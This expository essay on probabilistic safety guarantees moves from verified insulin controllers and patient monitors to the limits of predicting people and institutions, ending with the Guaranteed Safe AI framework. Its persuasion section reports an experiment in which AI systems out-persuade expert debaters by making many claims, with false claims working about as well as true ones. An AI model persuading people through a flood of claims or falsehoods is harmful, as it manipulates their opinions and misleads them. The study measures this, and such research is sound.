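A hospital may have thousands of records of what people eat but no reliable distribution for their glucose effectiveness. Let $\omega$ stand for the quantities with a known distribution and $v$ for those that could lie anywhere in a range $\mathcal V$. The probability of harm then has a lower and an upper limit:

$$\Pr(\text{harm for every } v\in\mathcal V)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{harm})\;\le\;\Pr(\text{harm for at least one } v\in\mathcal V).$$

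Suppose the bedtime controller treats the population of Ada, Ben and Cleo, and glucose effectiveness could be anywhere from 0.024 to 0.030. Ada stays in the safe range at every value, and Cleo leaves it at every value. Ben leaves it at 0.024, where his lowest glucose is 68 mg/dL, but stays in it at 0.030, where his lowest is 73. The probability of harm is therefore at least 0.5%, the share of people like Cleo, and at most 10%, the combined share of people like Cleo and Ben.

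Unlike a confidence interval, this interval doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Only better knowledge of glucose effectiveness can narrow it.

Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, used a tool called ProbReach to design insulin controllers in this way. ProbReach uses the same kind of solver as dReach to find which values of the random quantities lead to harm, and then measures the probability of those values. It returns an interval $[a,b]$ such that

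$$a\;\le\;\Pr(\text{harm}\mid v)\;\le\;b\qquad\text{for every } v \text{ in a given box}.$$

ProbReach can calculate this interval with certainty, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It can also use random sampling to search for the best $v$. The interval for the value it finds is then correct only with a stated confidence.

### An insulin controller with a proven meal limit

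In the insulin study, the random quantities were the sizes of three daily meals, with averages of 40, 90 and 60 grams of carbohydrate, and the times between them. The three gains of a PID controller had only a range. ProbReach searched for the gains with the lowest probability of failure, defined as glucose leaving the range of 72 to 288 mg/dL at any time during the day.

Shmarov and colleagues designed one controller for safety alone and three that also had to keep the accumulated deviation from the target below a limit, which was stricter for each successive controller.

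| Controller | Gain on current error (× 10⁻⁴) | Gain on accumulated error (× 10⁻⁷) | Gain on rate of change | 99% interval for the probability of failure | Largest first meal proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal insulin only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.973 to 1 | 69 g |
| Safety alone | −6.17 | −3.53 | −0.060 | 0.196 to 0.246 | 88 g |
| With loose limits on deviation | −6.39 | −3.00 | −0.057 | 0.313 to 0.363 | 88 g |
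| With stricter limits | −6.76 | −1.17 | −0.060 | 0.651 to 0.701 | 88 g |
| With the strictest limits | −5.42 | −7.55 | −0.062 | 0.971 to 1 | 88 g |

The gains are negative because the error is the target minus the measured glucose, so high glucose has to produce a positive dose.

The probabilities in the last three rows are high partly because they include days on which the controller's only failure was exceeding its limit on deviation. In 1,000 simulated days, glucose left the range on 17 to 22% of days with each of the four PID controllers. It never fell below 72 mg/dL, and it was above 288 mg/dL at most 0.45% of the time on average. With basal insulin only, glucose left the range every day and was too high almost a quarter of the time.

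The last column gives a worst-case guarantee. If the patient starts at 110 mg/dL and eats a first meal no larger than the listed size, glucose stays in range for 12 hours. The true limits may be higher, because ProbReach counts a meal size as safe only if it can prove that glucose will stay in range.

The paper attributes the failures to the second meal, which averages 90 grams, above the proven limit of 88. If 88 grams were also the true limit for that meal, more than half of all days would fail, but only a fifth do. The second meal's true limit must be higher, perhaps because insulin delivered after breakfast is still active.

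All these figures apply to one virtual patient, because the physiological parameters were fixed. ProbReach could treat insulin sensitivity as another random quantity or give it a range, and the guarantee would then cover variable patients. But the search for the safest gains already took about 26 hours of processor time. In the model, the controller also had continuous access to the exact glucose level. In the 2019 study that narrowly missed its target of 95% safe days, Shmarov and colleagues used noisy readings every five minutes, and they judged that fully formal methods couldn't yet handle so many random quantities.

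### A guarantee for every similar population

A population guarantee can fail because the analyst estimated the distribution of patients badly. A distributionally robust guarantee limits the failure rate for every distribution $D'$ within a distance $\eta$ of the fitted distribution $\hat D$:

$$\Pr_{\theta\sim D'}(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } D' \text{ with } W(D',\hat D)\le\eta.$$

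$W$ is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far patients' parameters would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018) uses it instead of f-divergences because they ignore how far apart two values are and can therefore admit irrelevant distributions.

*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) applies the idea to random disturbances. It uses the observed sample as $\hat D$ and makes $\eta$ large enough that the true distribution lies within $\eta$ of $\hat D$ with the desired confidence. The method also requires choosing the order of the distance. The Wasserstein distance of order $q$ averages the $q$-th power of each movement and takes the $q$-th root, so higher orders penalise large movements more.

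This choice has a large effect when failures are rare. In the earlier dosing example, the response to insulin is log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and a dose of 1.00 units is safe for 99% of patients. Suppose the population can differ from the fitted distribution by 0.01 on that scale, which corresponds to a 1% change in sensitivity. The table gives the largest dose that keeps the failure rate at or below 1% in every permitted population.

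| Permitted difference | Largest dose |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 units |
| Each patient up to 1% more sensitive | 0.99 units |
| Wasserstein distance of order 2, up to 0.01 | 0.84 units |
| Wasserstein distance of order 1, up to 0.01 | 0.33 units |

The dose in the last row is so small because an average movement of 0.01 can come entirely from 1% of patients. Each of them can move by 1 on the logarithmic scale, which makes them 2.7 times as sensitive, while everyone else stays the same. Hardly any real population would change this way, but the guarantee has to cover this case.

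An allowance of 0.01 for sampling error is also small. With 100 patients, the order-1 distance between the sample and the population averages about 0.04 in this example, and an allowance that large would reduce the dose to 0.02 units. Reducing the average distance to 0.01 takes about 1,500 patients. With many parameters, the distance generally shrinks much more slowly as the sample grows. For a failure rate of 1%, counting failures directly therefore requires far fewer patients than estimating the whole distribution accurately.

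Distributional robustness is less demanding if it only has to apply to a prediction range. In *When Environments Shift*, a planner widens such a range to allow for a shift, then chooses actions that are safe for every outcome in it. The paper proves that the whole run is then safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the ranges are valid despite the shift and the planner finds an action that meets the safety constraint at every step. An insulin controller may not always have such an action. If glucose is at 75 mg/dL and falling with a lot of insulin still active, it may drop too low even if the controller gives no more insulin.

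### Checking the assumptions during treatment

The predictive shield checks whether each dose looks safe. A device can also monitor whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) prove a system safe under explicit assumptions, build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates into one confidence value.

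For an insulin controller, one monitor might check whether the patient's state lies in the set from which the proof starts, and another whether recent glucose readings are consistent with the patient model. If the combined confidence $M$ is never more than $e$ above the true probability that all the assumptions hold, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}\mid M=p)\;\ge\;p-e.$$

The proof guarantees safety whenever its assumptions hold, so the patient is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. The proof doesn't limit false alarms, though. That would also require most violations of the assumptions to lead to harm, which isn't the case when the proof is very cautious.

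The combined confidence can be much less reliable than the separate estimates. A simple way to combine two monitors is to multiply their outputs. If each can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, a combined confidence of 99% guarantees only a probability of $(0.99-0.05)^2$, or about 88%, that both assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues also treat the two assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. This matters little at high confidence. For example, two assumptions that each hold with 95% probability hold together with a probability of 90.25% if they are independent, and at least 90% if they aren't.

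The researchers tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, each with two monitors. For the car, the combined estimate of the probability of safety was wrong by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 and 29 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, it was wrong by 11 points, about the same as the better of the two monitors. On the outputs where they were most overconfident, the combined monitors overestimated the probability of safety by about 18 points in both tests. A medical device would need much smaller errors than these.

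### Monitors that don't depend on the patient's parameters

A monitor that relies on an average patient model may raise false alarms for some patients and miss problems in others. *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber Physical Systems* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2018) describes monitors that discard the part of the measurements that depends on unknown parameters.

Their meal detector assumes that each glucose reading is a weighted sum of the last five readings and the last five insulin doses, plus a constant, the effect of any meal, and noise. The weights differ between patients, and nobody knows them. The detector collects the past readings and doses in the columns of a matrix $F$ and rescales the columns so that they are perpendicular and have length 1. For a series of readings $y$, it then calculates

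$$(I-FF^{\top})\,y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes everything in the readings that any choice of weights could have produced. The detector also divides the result by its length to remove the unknown noise level. It then tests what is left for the pattern that a meal would leave. The price is that the calculation also removes any part of the meal's effect that looks like a different choice of weights.

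The method runs two tests, one for each explanation of the readings. If both explanations fail, the monitor warns that the model is inaccurate, which could reveal a patient the model doesn't cover. If neither fails, it warns that there isn't enough data to decide between them. In theory, the false-alarm rate can be the same for every patient, but this requires restrictive assumptions about the noise, such as that errors are independent and normally distributed. These assumptions don't hold when a patient lies on their sensor for hours.

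In a test on a building's ventilation system, monitors based on a heat model for an open window missed 10% of faults when the window was open and 18% when it was closed. The parameter-invariant monitor missed about 10% in both cases.

The meal detector also did better than three earlier detectors on clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes, at a rate of about two false alarms a day.

| Detector | Meals detected | False alarms per day |
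|---|---|---|
| Parameter-invariant | 86.9% | 2.01 |
| Harvey | 79.4% | 1.97 |
| Dassau | 74.1% | 1.99 |
| Lee | 73.4% | 1.99 |

The parameter-invariant detector's results still varied between patients. At worst, it found only about 55% of a patient's meals or raised up to 3.7 false alarms a day, although the other detectors' worst results were worse.

If a detector catches 87% of three daily meals and raises two false alarms a day, over 40% of its alarms are false. A controller that gave a full mealtime dose after each alarm would be dangerous. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of systems that don't need meal announcements, finds that false alarms mainly affect safety and that their effect depends on the system's insulin limits. Late detection seems to matter more for high glucose after meals. Most of the evidence comes from simulations or controlled settings.

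Detection is also slow. *Performance of continuous glucose monitoring-based meal detection algorithms in young healthy adults* compares nine other detectors on 216 meals. They detected between 49% and 90% of the meals, with 0.12 to 2.42 false alarms a day, and took 37 to 61 minutes on average. The participants made their own insulin, so these figures may not apply to people with diabetes. But if a proof assumes a maximum meal size, a delay this long means much of the glucose from a larger meal may enter the blood before the monitor detects the meal.

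The researchers also built a monitor for infants under anaesthesia that detects when one lung is no longer receiving air. It predicted 88% of these events about 90 seconds before the drop in measured oxygen, with one false alarm an hour. A standard method that first estimates each infant's parameters detected only 18% at the same false-alarm rate. Even one false alarm an hour is a problem, because clinicians who hear too many tend to ignore alarms or switch them off.

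### When stopping the drug is dangerous

An alarm helps only if the device can then do something safe. Shmarov and colleagues discuss the Simplex architecture as an alternative to their method. In Simplex, the system switches from an advanced controller to a simpler one with a safety certificate when it is about to enter an unsafe state. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still keep the patient safe.

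Suppose a monitor watches Cleo and returns the pump to its basal rate when her glucose falls to 80 mg/dL. In the Bergman model, the insulin already in her body lowers her glucose to about 75 before it recovers, so the fallback works. If her glucose effectiveness were zero, the same switch would leave her glucose at about 33. The fallback depends on the same uncertain parameters as the original controller, so it needs its own proof.

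Switching off insulin is safe only for a limited time. Glucose rises, and within hours a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Insulin delivery also stops by accident when the tube or needle that carries the insulin fails. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes an algorithm that detected 71.8% of these failures with 0.28 false alarms a day. It detected them earlier than the patients did, but only when glucose was already fairly high.

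If the device stops the anaesthetic infusion, the patient may wake up during the operation, and if it continues at too high a rate, the patient may stop breathing. A fixed infusion rate isn't safe for everyone either. The natural fallback is to hand control to the anaesthetist, who needs enough warning to act and must still be paying attention.

Researchers have measured how often a fallback works in simulated diabetes patients. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) fits a monitor's rules to each patient and tests it with two controllers in two simulators. On a score that combines missed hazards and false alarms, the monitor's predictions were up to 1.4 times as accurate as those of monitors based on medical guidelines, model predictive control or machine learning. But the monitor averted a hazard only 54% of the time.

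Suppose a proof covers all but 3% of patients, the monitor detects 90% of the others in time, and the fallback protects 54% of those it detects. If false alarms do no harm, the share of patients harmed is at most

$$3\%\times(1-0.90\times0.54)=1.5\%.$$

The monitor and fallback therefore halve the bound, although these rates are themselves uncertain and may not hold for patients unlike those in the simulators. False alarms can also cancel the benefit. At two false alarms a day, nearly every patient covered by the original proof would regularly switch to the fallback, and the proof no longer applies after the switch unless it also covers the fallback starting from every state in which an alarm can occur.

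## How well can the responses of people and institutions be predicted?

A guarantee for an insulin controller depends on three facts about physiology. Researchers can measure how widely patients' parameters vary, the equations for glucose and insulin stay the same when a designer changes the controller, and there are many comparable patients to sample. The evidence on people and institutions is weaker on all three, though it is much stronger for the average response of a large group than for one person or institution.

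### Predicting what happens to one family

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how far detailed data on a family help to predict its future. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe the design. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000, with 12,942 variables per family from birth to age nine. They came from interviews with parents, teachers and children, and from visits to the home. The organisers also released six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and 160 teams tried to predict the same outcomes for the others. The score was

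$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average in the training data. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect.

The best predictions scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the child's grit, eviction, a parent's layoff and job training. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the truth, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much. The errors were largest for families that did experience an eviction or layoff, which are the kind of cases a safety guarantee would need to cover.

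In the earlier dosing example, a test with an $R^2$ of 0.2 would remove only about a tenth of the uncertainty and raise the safe dose for a typical patient from 0.81 to just 0.89 units. A test that removed two-thirds of the uncertainty raised the dose to 1.48 units.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to social science. The teams had to predict events up to six years after most of the data ended, whereas an insulin controller predicts the next few hours and corrects itself at the next reading. Salganik and colleagues also stress that predictability may differ for other outcomes, groups and time spans.

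### Language models as stand-ins for people

If a program could imitate people well enough, researchers could test a policy on simulated people, as engineers test controllers on virtual patients. The most ambitious attempt at such a program is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They used text transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices. They further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on data from 90% of the participants and kept the other 10% for testing.

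Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models, so it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned 57%. It also did better than a specialised model when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or added a third option to a task with two.

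These tests show Centaur everything a participant has done so far and ask for the next choice. Computing a reachable set or simulating a policy is harder because the model has to continue from its own predictions. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, which tests how people explore two options with unknown rewards, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8, and it explored in a similar way. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in simulations of the same kind of task, Centaur's behaviour didn't change with the number of choices left in the way people's does. In a card-sorting test, Centaur also kept following outdated rules more often than people do. Glucose forecasts have a similar weakness. The next reading is easy to predict from the last one, five minutes earlier, but a model that can do this can't necessarily predict a whole night.

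*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) raises the more basic objection that Centaur predicts how a story about someone else in an experiment continues, and never takes part in an experiment itself. It can therefore capture only those patterns of behaviour that are preserved when behaviour is described in text.

Centaur imitates participants in general, while a "digital twin" is a language model meant to imitate one particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

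| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Random answers score 0.629 on this measure, which makes the twins' accuracy less impressive than it looks. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins explain about 4% of the differences between people, similar to the weaker results of the Fragile Families Challenge. The twins' averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations per outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of about ten real people would be equally accurate.

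Five hundred answers are far more than a doctor knows about most patients, but they narrow the range of likely responses very little. So there is no good substitute yet for a parameter box around one person's behaviour.

### Average effects are easier to predict

A policymaker often needs to know only the average effect on a large group. Differences between individuals then matter less, because many of them cancel out.

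Human experts have a mixed record of predicting how people will respond. A megastudy tests many ideas at once on the same population. *Megastudies*, a review of the method, describes one in which 30 scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get 61,293 people to go to the gym more often. According to *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks. Impartial judges tried to forecast which programmes would work best, and failed. This was a hard test, because the programmes had the same goal and most of the effects were fairly similar.

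Past trials are not a reliable guide either. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) collected evaluations of 20 types of programme in developing countries, such as cash transfers, and found that the effects of the same type of programme varied widely between places. *Generalisability*, a teaching text on trial design, summarises the paper as showing that a similar earlier study predicts the direction of the effect correctly 61% of the time, and that a naive forecast of its size is typically wrong by about 249%. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, so the effect depends on who delivers the programme as well as on who receives it.

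*Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* mentions that the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks the problem is much smaller and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it.

More recently, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 US survey experiments and had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, and that the model's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

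Forecasts can correlate highly with results even if they get every effect's size wrong by the same factor, so Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured the errors directly. She gave language models the published plans of economic experiments, almost all randomised, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The table shows the errors in standard deviations of the outcome.

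| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 862 effects from 21 papers | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Pooled results of earlier trials of the same programme (2020 data) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The last row comes from different studies, so the comparison is rough. Always forecasting an effect of zero would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and GPT-6 Astra removed nearly half of that error. This is much better than the 5% to 20% that the best teams achieved for individual families.

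The models also gave a range for each effect that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, contained it 65% of the time. These ranges could be a start toward a population guarantee, but it would need much more evidence. The 862 effects come from only 21 papers, and effects from the same paper are not independent, just as 1,000 nights with one patient are not 1,000 patients. Even if every range in all 21 papers had been right, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure in up to 13% of new papers.

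Large errors are the bigger concern for a worst-case guarantee. If errors are normally distributed, the root-mean-square error is about 1.5 times the median error. The ratio is 2.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.3 for the pooled earlier trials. Most forecasts are close and a few are very far off, so the typical error is little help in judging how wide a safe parameter range would have to be.

Vivalt's sample may also favour the models. Of 14,103 possible questions, 1,459 had a result that matched closely enough to use, and well-documented experiments may be the easiest to forecast.

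### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulated person can give realistic answers and still react to a policy differently than a real person would. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, which measured how 11 short interventions affected their beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and environmental actions. Three language models simulated each participant from a profile, and two ordinary regression models served as a comparison.

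The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly more than the regressions' 23 to 24 points. But the simulated effects of the interventions were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.3 for the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10). Showing the models examples of similar people's answers improved the simulated answers, but made the estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error in the effect on action rose from 8 to 44 points.

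Part of the reason is that the models overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in the human data. In the simulated data it was 0.39 at first, and 0.75 when the researchers prompted the model to reason through a psychological theory.

Li and Ji used small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so the error sizes they found are probably out of date. But a controller still relies on predicting the difference that a dose makes, and a model may reproduce normal behaviour well without predicting that difference correctly.

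### When a new policy changes the equations

The body's response to insulin doesn't depend on the rule that a controller used to choose the dose, but people often respond to the rule itself. This objection is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who raised it in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy.

Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Suppose that unemployment $U$, in per cent, falls only when inflation $\pi$ is higher than people expected:

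$$U = 5-0.5\,(\pi-\pi^{e}),$$

where $\pi^{e}$ is expected inflation. For many years people have expected 2%. The data then fit the equation $U = 6-0.5\,\pi$ perfectly, and a central bank that relies on it would conclude that inflation of 6% brings unemployment down to 3%. It raises inflation to 6%, people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%. The bank now has high inflation and no benefit.

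More data from the old period would not have helped, because the estimated equation was exactly right for that period. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, hoping these would stay the same when the policy changed. An analyst can also treat expected inflation as a disturbance anywhere from 2% to 6%. The forecast for unemployment is then 3% to 5%, which is correct but of little use to a bank that wants to know whether the policy works.

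The critique is a warning and includes no estimate of how large the change will be. People may hardly notice a small adjustment, or may take years to react to it. The critique also applies to medical devices to some extent, because patients who trust a device may monitor themselves less.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Computer scientists have studied a related problem under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes when a model with settings $\theta$ is in use. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ (not the failure rate of earlier formulas) limits how much the outcomes change when the settings change:

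$$W\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

with $W$ the Wasserstein distance again. An obvious strategy is to retrain the model regularly on the outcomes that its last version produced. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that this settles at a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how sharply the model's error grows when its settings move away from the best ones, and $\beta$ measures how strongly changes in the data pull on those settings. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If one of the conditions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to settle.

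Suppose a bank supervisor publishes a monthly forecast of the share of depositors who will withdraw their savings. One per cent withdraw whatever the forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast frightens a further $\varepsilon$ per cent into withdrawing. Each month, the supervisor uses last month's outcome as the new forecast. In this example $\gamma=\beta$, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$.

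| Month | Forecast with ε = 0.5 | Forecast with ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.75% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.88% | 5.4% |
| Long run | 2% | keeps growing until the bank fails |

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses an example with the same mathematics. Its formula for the stable point gives $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 2% in the first case. Forecasts can also swing back and forth if people react against them, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam. In an example in *Performative Prediction*, the forecast alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

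*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition is easier to meet if part of the population doesn't react. If 40% of depositors never see the forecast, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 for the others is equivalent to 0.72 overall, and the forecast settles at about 3.6%.

A stable forecast is accurate but can still cause harm. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the supervisor's forecast of 2% is right every month, but half of the withdrawals happen only because of the forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. This happens when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, so the convergence condition holds and nothing in the retraining process would alert the designer.

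To use these results in a guarantee, an analyst needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ and can't get it from records made before the forecast existed. The supervisor would have to publish different forecasts and observe what depositors do, which is risky if $\varepsilon$ turns out to be 1.2.

### Do responses to human persuaders carry over to AI?

Even if people keep responding in the same way, a new influence may be stronger than any in the old data. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a text conversation changes someone's opinion on a UK policy issue. Across all their experiments, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows the change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

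| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 points |

The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the effect of the AI systems. A range drawn to cover all of these people would therefore have excluded the AI systems. The gap was larger when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising company.

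People may respond to AI persuaders much as they do to human ones. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human typing speed and message length, the systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and only 12 with them. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. If this explanation is right, a claim has about the same effect whether it comes from a human or an AI, and the AI systems simply made more claims than anyone had tested. But the experiments didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so that number may partly reflect some other cause of persuasion.

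Most of the effect had also worn off five to ten months later, when the change in opinion was 1.9 points after a conversation with AI and 0.4 points after one with a human, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. An old estimate of the lasting effect, based on conversations with humans, would be off by about 1.5 points for AI, far less than the immediate difference. Nobody knows yet what happens when people have such conversations every day. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and friends or doctors might do better.

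### One central bank is not a sample

A population guarantee needs a random sample of comparable cases, but a country has only one central bank and one legislature. If a tester observes one institution and it responds safely, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 95%.

Other countries' central banks could serve as further cases. If 30 of them all responded safely, the bound would be 9.5%, but only if they were a random and independent sample of the population the bank in question belongs to. Central banks watch each other and face the same global crises, so their responses aren't independent. It also isn't clear which banks are comparable, because a bank with its own currency and one that has tied its currency to the dollar may respond to the same event in opposite ways.

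The tester could also count decisions instead of institutions. A central bank that decides on interest rates eight times a year takes over 37 years to make the 299 decisions needed for a 1% bound. In that time its leadership, its legal mandate and the economy will change, and successive decisions depend on each other. A legislature's membership changes at every election, and a single vote can depend on a few people who are as hard to predict as anyone else.

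A correct bound for the whole group would still be of limited use. A hospital that treats thousands of patients can accept that a controller fails for a few of them, because the others benefit. But when one institution matters to an entire country, safe responses from 99% of similar institutions would do little to offset its failure. The forecasting studies above don't solve this problem, because they measure the responses of many people, not the decisions of a single institution.

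In one respect, institutions are easier to predict than patients, because many of their limits are written down. A law may specify which assets a central bank can buy or how many votes a legislature needs for a decision. An analyst can treat such rules as limits on what can happen, like the maximum rate of an insulin pump. But unlike the pump's maximum rate, these rules can often be changed by a vote of the legislature itself.

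### Stable crowds and unpredictable bodies

Some responses of large groups are stable, so society and physiology differ less sharply than these examples suggest. When a government raises cigarette taxes, people buy fewer cigarettes, and economists have estimated the size of this response in many countries. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants.

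Averages can be stable even if individuals are unpredictable. Suppose that each of 10,000 families has a 6% chance of eviction a year, independently of the others, and nobody can tell which families will be evicted. The total will still be between about 550 and 650 in 95% of years. This range holds only if the evictions are independent. A recession raises the risk for all the families at once, and the total can then be far outside the range.

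Much of the variation in physiology can't be predicted. Insulin absorption varies even within one person, and none of Visentin's virtual patients matched the same real person at both dinner and breakfast. Good insulin controllers still keep people safe because a guarantee needs only limits on forecast error that hold while the controller is in use, and frequent measurements to correct forecasting mistakes. A glucose sensor provides a new reading every five minutes, whereas a government may wait months or years to learn how people have responded to a new law.

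## What could a guaranteed-safe AI system promise about people and institutions?

When the evidence about people's responses arrives months late, a safety guarantee has to rely more on prediction than on correction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems write such predictions down and prove safety relative to them. Their framework has three parts:

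- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs change the world around it.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

For an insulin controller, these could be the patient model, the safe glucose range and a tool like dReach.

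In the formal definition, a policy $\pi$ chooses the system's next action based on everything the system has observed and done. A world model $m$ lists what may happen after each action in each state of the world. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, for instance the probability that all effects stay acceptable. The verifier calculates or estimates $\psi(\pi,m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as 0.99 or higher.

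The definition also requires society to decide how much risk to permit, ideally by collective deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

### One model, a set or a distribution

The guarantee can use a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. With a set $\mathcal M$, the system has to be safe in every model:

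$$\psi(\pi,m)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } m\in\mathcal M.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is a worst-case guarantee, and $\mathcal M$ plays the role of the parameter box. With a distribution $P$, the claim resembles a population guarantee:

$$\Pr_{m\sim P}\big(\pi \text{ is safe in } m\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

The resemblance is partly misleading. A hospital treats many patients, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ means about one in a hundred comes to harm. There is only one world, and $P$ usually describes how strongly the analyst believes in each model of it. In that case, $\varepsilon=0.01$ means the analyst gives a 1% probability to the models in which the system is unsafe. If one of those models is correct, the system may fail for everyone at once.

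The confidence level is also missing, because nobody can draw a random sample of worlds. An analyst can give a confidence level only for events that repeat, such as price changes on different evenings.

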